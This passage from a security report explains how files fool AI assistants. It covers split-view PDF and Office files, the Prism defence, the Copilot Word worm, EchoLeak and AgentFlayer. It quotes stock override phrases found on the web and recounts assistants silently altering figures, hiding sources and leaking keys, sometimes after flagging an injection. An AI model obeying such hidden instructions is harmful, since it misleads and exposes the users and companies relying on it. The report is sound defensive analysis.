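| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 86% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 82% |
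| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Antigravity (Google) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of all trials and 75% of trials on chat assistants. The number-format attack worked at least nine times out of ten on every system except Antigravity. This is the most worrying result for a purchasing department, because the attack hides no text and the false number is actually in the cell.

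Li used only a few documents for each attack, so ten successes out of ten show that a system consistently misreads a particular file, but not that it would misread every file of that kind.

### Why a better model does not solve the problem

The coding agents differed mainly in how they opened the files. Copilot CLI and Codex used standard extraction, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts. Antigravity sometimes reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

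To test the models separately from the extractor, Li gave extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Li used four of the attacks and left out the reversed clause, because its order depends on the extractor. Every model gave the false answer in all ten trials of each attack when the text came from an ordinary extractor, and answered correctly when it came from a clean version of the document. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those too, so the sum matched.

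The document app Notion lets users choose among several models, and Li tried the attacks on four of them. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the extracted text alone and failed every trial. Grok 4.6 also used a vision model to process the displayed document, and resisted all five attacks.

The Office study by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion with many more documents. They found 21 ways to make the content an extractor reads from an Office file differ from what a person sees, and applied each to ten documents based on real financial reports. Four APIs that accept Office files repeated the false content in 48% to 76% of trials. The false content appeared in none of the 840 control trials, for which the researchers had removed the manipulated content.

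The same 16 of the 21 techniques worked on three Claude models of very different ability (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) because all three received text from the same extraction software. Small changes to that software can matter more than a new model. For example, the converter pandoc 3.8.3 missed a text box outside the page, but version 3.10 included it. A company that tests an assistant once may therefore get different results later if the provider updates the software without announcing it.

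### How a PDF can have two readings

A PDF consists largely of instructions for drawing shapes on a page. A viewer displays a letter by using a numeric code in the file to find the matching shape in a font. Software that extracts the text may instead look up the code in a separate table of characters. This table helps people search, copy and listen to documents, but nothing forces it to match the shapes in the font. The same code can therefore be displayed as "R" and extracted as "A".

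*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested this technique and 24 others on 16 PDF programs and seven commercial AI services. It calls the resulting files "split-view PDFs".

| Type | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The page shows "SAFE", but a text label meant for accessibility says "FRAUD" |
| Hidden text | 11 | Text is transparent, outside the page or underneath another object |
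| Changed order | 3 | The file stores a table column by column, although a person reads it row by row |
| Ambiguous fonts | 8 | Font information is missing, so extractors guess the characters differently |

Each of the 25 techniques worked on at least one program. PDFium, which Chrome uses, was vulnerable to 22 of them, and Adobe Acrobat to nine. The text these programs extract therefore differs from one program to another, as well as from the visible page.

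Liu and Ming then asked the AI services to summarise documents or answer short questions about them. As in Li's tests, the files contained false content but no instructions for the models. They counted a technique as successful if it worked at least once in ten tries, though about 95% of the successful combinations of technique, task and service worked at least eight times. None of the 1,260 control runs with unmanipulated files produced the false content.

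| Service tested | Techniques that worked through the API | Through the chat website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

The two Qwen figures come from different models. The main tests used models available in March 2026, and providers have since replaced many of them. GPT-5.5, which the researchers added later, was vulnerable to 18 techniques instead of 21. Tiny, flattened and off-page text no longer worked against it, but replaced text still did.

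On Gemini's chat website, none of the researchers' techniques worked with documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The most likely explanation is that Gemini processed short documents as images and switched to extracted text for long ones, perhaps to save money. Users saw no sign of the switch. A framework contract can easily exceed 120 pages, and a supplier could pad a shorter document with harmless appendices.

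### Invisible characters and text in pictures

Even plain text can contain characters that people cannot see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes "tag" characters that duplicate the English letters, digits and punctuation. Virtually no font displays them, but several leading models read them as normal text, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes another way to hide text, which uses two invisible characters as the zeros and ones of a binary code. A 12-character message then takes 96 invisible characters, which the model has to decode.

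*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Some could be visible in other programs. An extractor can remove tag characters with little loss, but it should not delete every invisible character, because some languages need them. Persian uses one in ordinary spelling.

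Text in pictures causes the opposite problem, because the person sees it and the model may not. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, ChatGPT discards pictures in Word files and, on plans other than Enterprise, in PDFs too. If a supplier pastes "Prices exclude freight" into a Word quotation as a picture, the buyer can read the condition but ChatGPT cannot.

Ordinary size limits can also hide content from the model. OpenAI's API reads only the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet and adds a model-written summary, according to a post on its developer forum, *Responses API now has expanded file input types*. The answer could therefore omit a surcharge in row 1,200, even if nobody intended to deceive.

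### Why security scanners miss these files

Malware scanners look for harmful code, and prompt-injection scanners look for text that tries to give the model instructions. A false price in hidden text is neither, and the file containing it follows the format's rules and opens normally, so scanners have nothing to flag. Hidden text can also contain instructions, but an attacker who only wants to change a number doesn't need them.

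A scanner could instead flag every file that contains hidden content, but many ordinary files have some. Li checked 2,229 Office files from government websites and open-data portals. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of presentations, hidden text in 7% of Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets. Footers, which an extractor might drop, appeared in 56% of Word documents. Suppose a company receives 10,000 presentations, and one has a false claim in its speaker notes. At the 71% rate, a scanner that flags speaker notes would flag about 7,100 files to catch that one.

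Some signs are rarer and more useful. Liu and colleagues searched 4,263 public Office files for the structures behind their 21 techniques. Sixteen of these, including hidden sheets and hidden Word text, appeared in fewer than 2% of files of the relevant type. These rates are lower than Li's, probably because the two studies used different collections of files. Before using such a scanner, a company should measure how often its own suppliers' files trigger it.

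PDF scanners have the same problem. Liu and Ming built one that looks for the structures behind their 25 techniques. It flagged replaced text in only 0.46% of 5,000 PDFs from the web, so that warning is worth investigating. But it flagged suspicious fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers checked 30 of these warnings by hand, and all were harmless, mostly side effects of academic typesetting software.

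Filters that remove hidden text solve only part of the problem. The PDF extractor OpenDataLoader removed some kinds of hidden text but still passed on text that had been replaced or reordered. Kimi's service usually removed whole hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters added to the end of a short code shown on the page.

### Prism: following the display rules

Li's proposed defence, Prism, tries to give the model the same content that a person sees. The Office standard settles most questions about what is visible, so a program can answer them without drawing the page. Prism works in five steps:

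1. It collects every piece of content in the file, including footers and notes.
2. It removes anything that the normal view hides.
3. It applies number formats and other display rules.
4. It puts the pieces in order where the standard defines one.
5. It joins them into the text for the model.

This turns the stored million back into $1,000, removes the false audit claim and restores the pressure limit. It takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, a popular extractor from Microsoft.

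The standard does not settle every case. In another of Li's examples, a Word document says "the contract is valid", with a floating text box containing "not". A reader may see "the contract is not valid", depending on where the program places the box. In such cases, Prism draws the page with two different programs and has a vision model read both images. Prism uses the results if they agree and otherwise marks the passage as ambiguous.

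Drawing and reading the page takes about 12 seconds. About 21% of the Word documents in Li's sample contained a text box or drawing text, so this step would take around 2.5 seconds per Word document on average. Nearly every presentation would need the full 12 seconds, which is tolerable for a single upload but slow for a company indexing a million old slide decks.

Prism corrected all five attacks. Li also created 28 variations of the four attacks that don't depend on slide layout. The three models gave the false answer all 84 times with ordinary extraction and never with Prism. The results are strong, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and someone who knows how Prism works could look for gaps. For instance, text half a point high got past the fast part of Prism, and Li has not yet tested whether the slower part catches it. The fast part also doesn't cover PowerPoint content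 or the text in Excel charts and print headers.

A provider can also keep its existing extractor and use Prism to check the output. Used this way, Prism raised warnings for 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%). Several of these warnings were about real differences, such as text outside the visible slide. To avoid flagging ordinary layouts, the check ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it would miss the reversed indemnity clause. Prism handles that clause correctly when it replaces the extractor.

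### Reading pages as images

A simpler defence is to turn each page into an image and have the model read that. This keeps hidden text and false character tables from entering the context directly, but only if the provider also withholds the extracted text. OpenAI says its API, like Claude's, sends both the text and the page images of a PDF to models that can read images. Google has supplied both since Gemini 3, according to its *Document understanding*. Liu and Ming's attacks worked on all three companies' APIs, so giving a model the correct page image does not reliably stop it from using the false text.

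Cost and processing time discourage providers from using images everywhere. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text and 7,000 as text plus images, according to Anthropic. The gap can be smaller on Gemini, which counts a page image as 258 tokens by default. Liu and Ming needed more than 20 seconds on average to render an academic paper and recognise its text, while their scanner took less than 0.3 seconds.

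Images have weaknesses of their own. A large spreadsheet doesn't fit on a page, and an image of it loses the formulas. The software that draws the image can also make mistakes. One of the two programs Prism uses misread the number format in Li's budget example, so Prism works out numbers from the file instead. Images are still the better choice for a short document on which a large payment depends.

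A provider could also compare the image with the extracted text and pass on only what matches. *PhantomLint* (2025) does part of this for PDFs and web pages. It recognises the text in an image of the page, finds words that appear only in the file, and checks whether they look like a prompt for a model. The last step reduces false alarms, but a hidden price would probably pass because it doesn't look like a prompt. Comparing words alone would also miss the reversed clause, because both versions contain the same words.

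A buyer can save a supplier's spreadsheet as a PDF from Excel and upload that instead, without waiting for the provider to change anything. The PDF should contain the displayed values rather than the stored ones and leave out hidden rows. White text stays in the PDF, so a screenshot is safer for a short table.

### Showing the user the extracted text

Assistants rarely show people the text extracted from a file. Doing so would cost the provider almost nothing and would work for every file format. A buyer who saw "1,000,000" beside a spreadsheet that shows "$1,000" would notice the discrepancy at once.

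Few people would read all of it, though, since a 30,000-token quotation is about 22,000 words and takes roughly an hour and a half to read. A reversed clause would also look normal unless the buyer compared it with the original. Highlighting only the differences between the extracted text and the displayed page would be more useful, but the provider would first need something like Prism to find them.

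A more practical option is for the assistant to cite the cell or page behind each important number, so that the buyer can check it against the original file in Excel or a PDF viewer. Checking ten prices takes a few minutes, and a false value is obvious once someone compares the two versions. An excerpt shown by the assistant isn't enough, because it may come from the same faulty extraction. This check doesn't help when software compares quotations automatically and nobody opens the files.

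## How instructions hidden in a file change what the assistant does

A supplier can hide an instruction in a quotation for the buyer's assistant to rank that supplier first. If the assistant follows it, the supplier comes first whatever the other quotations contain. A hidden false price is less flexible because the supplier has to choose it before seeing any rival's bid. This kind of prompt injection works because the model can't reliably distinguish the buyer's request from text in the supplier's file.

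### One sequence of tokens

When the buyer asks for a comparison, the software joins the provider's instructions, the buyer's request and the quotations into one sequence of tokens, usually with markers to show where each part begins. The model repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next and adds one to the sequence, and no separate program decides which sentences are commands.

A model follows the user's instructions rather than those in a document mostly because of its training. Developers reward answers that do what the user asks and treat the document as material to work on, which makes such answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. An operating system blocks access to a locked file regardless of how the request is worded, but a model's response to an instruction hidden in a supplier's file depends on the wording, the surrounding text and, in part, chance.

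The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers could inject prompts indirectly, by planting instructions in content that an assistant would later read.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language applications use to query a database. Suppose a purchasing website builds its query by filling the blank in "show the orders of supplier ___" with whatever a visitor types. If a visitor types a name followed by a fragment of SQL, the database may treat the fragment as part of the command and show every supplier's orders. In both attacks, the system treats text that should be data as an instruction.

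Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database never interprets that text as part of the command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, an NCSC technical director, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads security teams to expect a complete fix. SQL injection can be prevented by writing the database command with a placeholder, so that whatever the user enters there is treated only as data. A language model has no equivalent of that placeholder. Developers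 can label a document as data or train the model to give instructions priority, but the model still uses all the text as tokens for predicting the next one.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. Here, the supplier can't open the price limits but the assistant can, so the supplier tries to get the assistant to open them. David C thinks programmers may never fully fix this flaw in a language model, as they can in an ordinary program. The advice to companies is to limit the damage the model can do, or not to use one where they can't accept the remaining risk.

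His argument describes current models well, but it doesn't rule out a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Even that would solve only part of the problem, because users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a file, such as the scoring rules in a purchasing manual. Databases don't have this difficulty because they never need to run data, such as a supplier's name, as a command.

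### What an attacker can gain

Any assistant that reads files can give a false answer because of instructions hidden in them. For example, hidden instructions in a supplier's quotation might make the assistant rank that supplier first or leave a surcharge out of its summary, and the buyer would see what looks like an ordinary recommendation.

Businesses already try to influence assistants in this way. Microsoft (2026) found numerous attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories through web links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. In Microsoft's example, a link behind a button makes the assistant remember a fictitious company, Relecloud, as the best cloud provider for enterprise investments. Because the instruction stays in memory, one click could bias comparisons a buyer asks for months later. These attacks use links rather than uploaded files, but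 a supplier would have the same motive to hide instructions in a file.

An attacker can make the assistant take an unwanted action only if it has suitable tools. An assistant that can send mail might accept the quotation on the buyer's behalf or send the supplier the price limits. One that can edit shared files might change the scores in an evaluation spreadsheet. David C suggests judging the possible damage by imagining that the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. By that test, adding a mail connector to an assistant that could only summarise files greatly increases the risk, even though the model is the same.

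An attacker may also want the instruction to spread to other files and users. Assistants write documents as well as read them, so an instruction that makes the assistant copy it into a new document can reach people who never received the original.

### A Word document that copies its own instructions

On July 28, 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The attack then works as follows:

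1. The analysis contains instructions in small white type on a white page.
2. The employee asks Copilot to draft a financial report using the analysis as a source. Copilot removes colours and font sizes before passing the text to the model, which therefore receives the instructions as ordinary text.
3. One part of the instructions makes Copilot alter the company's own figures in the report. In the demonstration, it halved every one.
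4. Another part makes Copilot add the instructions to the end of the report, again in white. The wording presents this as a way to track sources and keep the document readable.
5. Copilot mentions neither change, and the employee shares the report.
6. A colleague uses the report as a source for another document, and the same thing happens again without the original file.

A file with hidden instructions can affect the assistant even if nobody attaches it to the chat. *Hidden instructions in the document* (Topfer, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the victim asked only for a quarterly report, and Copilot searched the victim's OneDrive and found the file itself. If an employee saves a supplier's document to look at later, that may therefore be enough to set off the attack.

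Researchers had already demonstrated self-copying prompts in AI email assistants with a program called Morris II. Måløy describes his attack as one of the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in a mainstream office product. Willison (2026) has seen many instructions hidden as white text on a white background, for example in job applications, but says Måløy's attack is the first he has seen that is designed to copy itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that Copilot has 30 million paid seats.

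Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days before he would publish, and extended this twice, to 144 days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| April 3 | Microsoft releases its first fix, a new editing feature called "Edit with Copilot" |
| April 9 | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, but a new prompt that manipulates financial figures does |
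| July 14 | Microsoft releases its second fix, an upgrade of the model to GPT-5.5 |
| July 15 | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6 |
| July 28 | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings", according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026). This is compatible with Måløy's account if Microsoft blocked the prompts he had reported and he then wrote others. A new model may follow hidden instructions less often, but it still processes the document and the request as one sequence. A model that checks a file for hostile instructions has the same weakness because, in Måløy's words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection."

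Måløy withheld his exact prompts, so outsiders can't verify that reworded versions work on the newer models. In early August, Topfer knew of no independent reproduction and no real attacks. Microsoft did confirm the original behaviour, so Måløy isn't the only source for the basic mechanism.

It is harder to say how far such a worm would spread. If each poisoned document becomes a source for *r* new documents on average, and the instructions are copied into a share *s* of them, each poisoned document produces *r* × *s* more. With *r* = 5 and *s* = 30%, that is 1.5, and one document would lead to about 58 in the tenth generation (1.5¹⁰). If a fix cut *s* to 10%, each would produce only 0.5 more and the outbreak would die out, although a researcher could still reproduce the attack. It is hard to estimate *s* from a demonstration of two generations.

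Microsoft advises customers to review AI-generated content before sharing it. Someone who knows last quarter's revenue would probably notice a halved figure, but ordinary proofreading won't reveal white text. Topfer recommends selecting everything in a copy of the document and setting the font colour to automatic and the size to 11. This reveals the kind of hidden text Måløy used, but not text hidden with Word's "Hidden" setting. It also doesn't help with an instruction worded like an ordinary sentence. Måløy also proposed that generated documents carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits, TechRadar reports. Such a record wouldn't stop the worm, but a company could use it to find the infected files.

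### One poisoned file in a shared store

Hidden instructions in a supplier's quotation affect one conversation when the buyer uploads the file, but if the buyer saves it in a SharePoint folder that all staff can read, the instructions can affect anyone whose question makes the assistant retrieve it. Permission checks don't prevent this, because everyone is allowed to read the file. The supplier needs no access to the company's systems, since employees routinely save documents from outside.

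A hidden instruction can affect the assistant only if the search returns the passage containing it. An instruction on page 40 does nothing if the search returns only a passage from page 3. To make retrieval more likely, an attacker can put the instruction next to text that resembles a likely question, such as "Which supplier offers the best price for bearings?", and repeat the pair throughout the file. A large store offers little protection because the search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so the poisoned passage may come first even if its file is one among a million.

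The model then has to follow the instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models on instructions taken from real web pages. The models followed them in 3.9% of trials when given the page as plain text. At that rate, a supplier who hides an instruction in a quotation has about a 1 in 26 chance of success if the buyer uploads it once. If employees ask 50 questions a day about bearing suppliers and the search returns the poisoned passage each time, the assistant would follow the instruction about twice a day. The rate is only a rough guide, because the models in this test summarised web pages and did not search a company's files, but repetition makes success more likely whatever the rate.

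Repeated questions also make the attack harder to notice, because a buyer who gets a strange answer may ask again, get a normal one and forget about the first. Deleting the file doesn't correct reports that employees have already written from the assistant's answers, and if the instruction copies itself, some of those reports will contain it too.

### What people hide on the web

The instructions in that test came from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive of the web from October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

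The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, roughly the number of separate websites, and the sites' own operators had written about 80% of the injections. The true number of injections must be higher, because a search for stock phrases misses instructions such as "when comparing suppliers, note that this one is preferred", and a site can show injections only to AI visitors.

Injections from two other search services brought the collection to 15,387. People often reuse the same wording, and 54 templates account for 95% of the cases. The table shows the apparent purposes of the injections. One injection can have several purposes.

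| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return a long series of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your response |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
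| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system instructions |

Most of these people were trying to annoy or block bots that copy their sites. Fewer than one in a thousand injections were attempts to steal data, but public web pages are a poor place to look for such attempts, because an attacker who wants a particular company's price limits would send that company a file. The 1,521 promotional injections, 48 of which recommend a job candidate, are closer to the purchasing example.

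About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Most of those were in places browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code or technical headers the server sends with it. Others were hidden by matching the text colour to the background, using tiny type or overlapping elements. Injections also tend to last, since 66% of the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

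The input format made a large difference to whether the models followed the hidden instructions. The success rate was 3.9% for plain text but 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the displayed page, probably because the snapshot preserved clues about what was visible. The rate was also low for the page's raw code, but partly because the code was too long for some models to process. This is a concern for document assistants, which often read files as plain text.

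Small models followed 8% of the plain-text instructions. Commercial models with undisclosed designs followed 0.6% of instructions across all formats and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their trials. In six cases, a model flagged the instruction as malicious but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates probably understate what a determined supplier could achieve. The instructions were mostly crude, and nobody had adapted them to the models or the task. A supplier who knows the buyer will ask for a price comparison can write an instruction that looks like part of that comparison.

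### Detecting hidden instructions in PDFs

A scanner could flag text as suspicious because it is hidden. A sentence asking the reader to treat an offer as the best one might be ordinary sales language, but it is much more suspicious if someone has placed it outside the visible page. Converting the file to plain text removes the evidence that the sentence was hidden, so a scanner that runs afterwards can check only the wording.

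For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 4,983 one-page documents, including memos, invoices and forms, and made altered copies for a total of 29,322 PDFs. Of these, 9,774 contained hidden instructions, for example to reveal data, misuse a tool or distort a summary. The instructions were in text that was invisible, white, tiny or off the page, and the researchers checked that text extraction exposed them but the displayed page did not. The other files were harmless, but many were altered copies of the same documents that contained instructions, so a detector could not do well on these pairs simply by noticing that a program had edited the file.

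The researchers then tested several detectors on 2,919 files they had kept out of training. The F1 score in the table combines the share of injected files a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | What it examines | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
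| Fixed rules | Rule-based check | 0.623 |
| XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | PDF structure and extracted text | 0.960 |

PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, found only 25% of the injected files, while the hybrid detector found 971 of 973. Structure alone was not enough to identify injected files either, since harmless files can contain unusual formatting. The hybrid detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless partner in all 973 pairs.

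Another text-only detector scored a perfect 1, but it had partly learned to recognise marker phrases that the researchers' software had put around the hidden instructions. The researchers rightly discounted that result, since a real supplier's file would have no such markers, and they removed the markers from the text they gave the hybrid detector.

The hybrid detector also raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. At that rate, a company would have to check about 400 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless PDFs it received.

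The detector did worse on hiding methods it hadn't seen in training. When the researchers removed every training example that spells out an instruction using letters from otherwise ordinary text, the detector ranked the injected file above its partner in only 42% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The documents were synthetic, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. The study didn't measure whether an assistant would have obeyed the instructions in the files the detector missed.

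### Hidden instructions as a defence

Some hidden instructions are meant to catch people who misuse an assistant. Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers upload the PDF to a chatbot and submit its answer as their own. The company Pangram reported that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. A conference can hide an instruction in each paper that human readers don't see but that makes a chatbot refuse to review the paper or include a particular phrase in its review.

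*IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions to identify 398 reviewers who had broken its rules. The conference then rejected those reviewers' own submissions without review. The paper's own system, also called IntraGuard, places hidden text inside a PDF's existing page instructions, where it is harder for filters to separate from the real text. The researchers tested it on seven commercial chatbot settings and papers from 12 conferences and journals. Instructions to refuse or give a warning worked in up to 76% of cases, and instructions to include a phrase worked in up to 84%.

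A purchasing department could use the same method in a tender to find out which bidders let a chatbot write their offers. It would have to interpret the results carefully, because a bidder might use a chatbot only to summarise the tender and then copy a phrase from the summary.

The high success rates suggest that instructions hidden in a supplier's file could also work on a buyer's chatbot. The conference doesn't know which chatbot a reviewer will use or what the reviewer will ask, and a supplier usually knows just as little about the buyer. Chatbots may be less willing to disclose price limits than to add a harmless phrase to a review. But a request to describe one supplier as reliable looks almost as harmless, and it could decide who gets the contract.

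## How private data leaves the conversation

A hidden instruction that moves a supplier to the top of a comparison succeeds as soon as the buyer reads the answer. Obtaining the buyer's price limits is harder because the supplier also has to get them out of the conversation, which security researchers call exfiltration.

### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: the assistant can reach private data, its context contains text the attacker wrote, and it has a way to send data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. The buyer's routine comparison already puts the price limits and the supplier's text in the same context, so the supplier could steal the limits if the assistant can also send data out.

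Loading an image can be enough to leak private data. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full web address to the server that stores it, and the server usually records that address in a log. If the address ends in "?limit=11.40", the log now contains a price limit. A supplier who owns the server only has to read the log to learn the limit, and the image can be a single transparent dot. Most software accepts addresses of about 2,000 characters, enough for roughly 150 part numbers with their prices.

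By June 2025 Willison had seen attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. That tends to be the easiest condition to remove, because people want an assistant to read both their own files and other people's but rarely need it to load images from a stranger's server.

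### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot load an image

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which it called the first zero-click attack on a major AI application. The attacker only had to send an email to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how it worked:

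1. The email reads like instructions for the person receiving it and never mentions AI, so it gets past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts.
2. The email is long and repeats the same instructions under headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. Each part matches different questions in Copilot's search.
3. The victim asks Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with the company's own documents.
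4. The instructions ask for the most sensitive information in the context, placed inside the address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers. The filter recognises the usual way of writing them in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting, but misses a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
6. The victim's browser tries to load the image. It may load images only from sites on a list set by Microsoft, and the attacker's server isn't on it. Microsoft Teams is, and one Teams address fetches whatever other address the request contains. The browser therefore contacts Teams, and Teams passes the data to the attacker.

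The victim clicked nothing and didn't have to open the email. Copilot's answer didn't list the email as a source because the email included an instruction for its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons.

Four safeguards failed here: the classifier, the link filter, the list of permitted sites and the display of sources. Four safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through only one attack in 10,000 if their failures were independent and random. But a gap in a link filter or a list of sites works every time once somebody has found it, and an attacker can look for it in their own Copilot account before sending any email. Chance mainly affected whether the search retrieved the email and whether the model followed the instructions in it.

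An attacker using EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had fetched. The attacker would have obtained the price limits only if they were also in that context, for example because the buyer had just asked about them.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 11, according to Willison's note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025). Ravia says that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft.

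### AgentFlayer: an uploaded file that searched a connected drive

*AgentFlayer*, an attack on ChatGPT that Zenity Labs published in August 2025, started with an uploaded document. The researchers wanted to steal API keys, which work like passwords between programs, from the victim's Google Drive. They hid instructions in the document, in white type one pixel high, and had the victim ask ChatGPT for a summary.

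The hidden text said the request for a summary was a mistake. It then described a developer who needed the keys before a deadline, a story meant to keep the model from refusing to handle passwords. The text told ChatGPT to search the connected drive, put any keys it found into an image address and not mention the search.

The researchers' first attempt failed because ChatGPT sends an image's address to a safety check before loading it, and the check rejected their logging site. They then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's service for storing files online, which ChatGPT accepted. Anyone can rent this storage and switch on a log that records every request, including any data in the address. By the time the victim saw the picture in the answer, the keys were in the attacker's log. Zenity Labs described no fix for the Azure route.

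A buyer who uploads only the quotation and keeps the price limits out of the chat can still have those limits leaked if a connector gives the assistant access to the drive where they are stored. The attacker could also be an employee rather than a supplier. Zenity Labs points out that a dishonest employee could add hidden instructions to every shared document they can edit and wait for colleagues to upload one.

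Such an attack may continue after the user closes the chat. The security company Radware found it could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that kept leaking data from later conversations, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. One version started with a malicious email and another with a file the user shared with ChatGPT.

### Why a list of trusted sites was not enough

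Both attacks sent data through a site that the assistant's maker trusted. Willison's running collection, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, covers similar cases in several other products.

| Trusted site | Product | How the data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Teams fetched any address in the request |
| Azure Blob Storage | ChatGPT | The attacker rented storage and logged requests |
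| Google Forms | Superhuman, an email assistant | The attacker's form saved data from the address |
| A former Salesforce domain | Salesforce Agentforce | The domain had expired and the researchers registered it |
| Anthropic's API | Claude Cowork | The assistant uploaded files with the attacker's own access key |
| webhook.site | Google Antigravity | The site lets anyone record incoming requests |

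A list of trusted sites controls which server receives a request first, but not where the data ends up. The list is safe only if no site on it forwards requests or stores data for strangers, and none of the domains changes hands. Microsoft's list for the Copilot page had about 30 entries to check, and one of them covered every SharePoint site, including any that an attacker might set up.

Leaks are hard to prevent even when an assistant can reach only approved domains. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for longer office tasks, ran in a sandbox with this restriction, but the approved domains included Anthropic's own API. Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes how hidden instructions made the assistant upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

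Anthropic uses a stricter rule for the tool that lets Claude open web pages. Claude can open an address only if the user typed it or a search returned it, so it can't build a new address with private data inside. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in this rule, because Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with one link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by opening the links that spelled the user's name. Claude never wrote an address, but the order in which it opened the links revealed the name. Paul also got the user's home city and employer.

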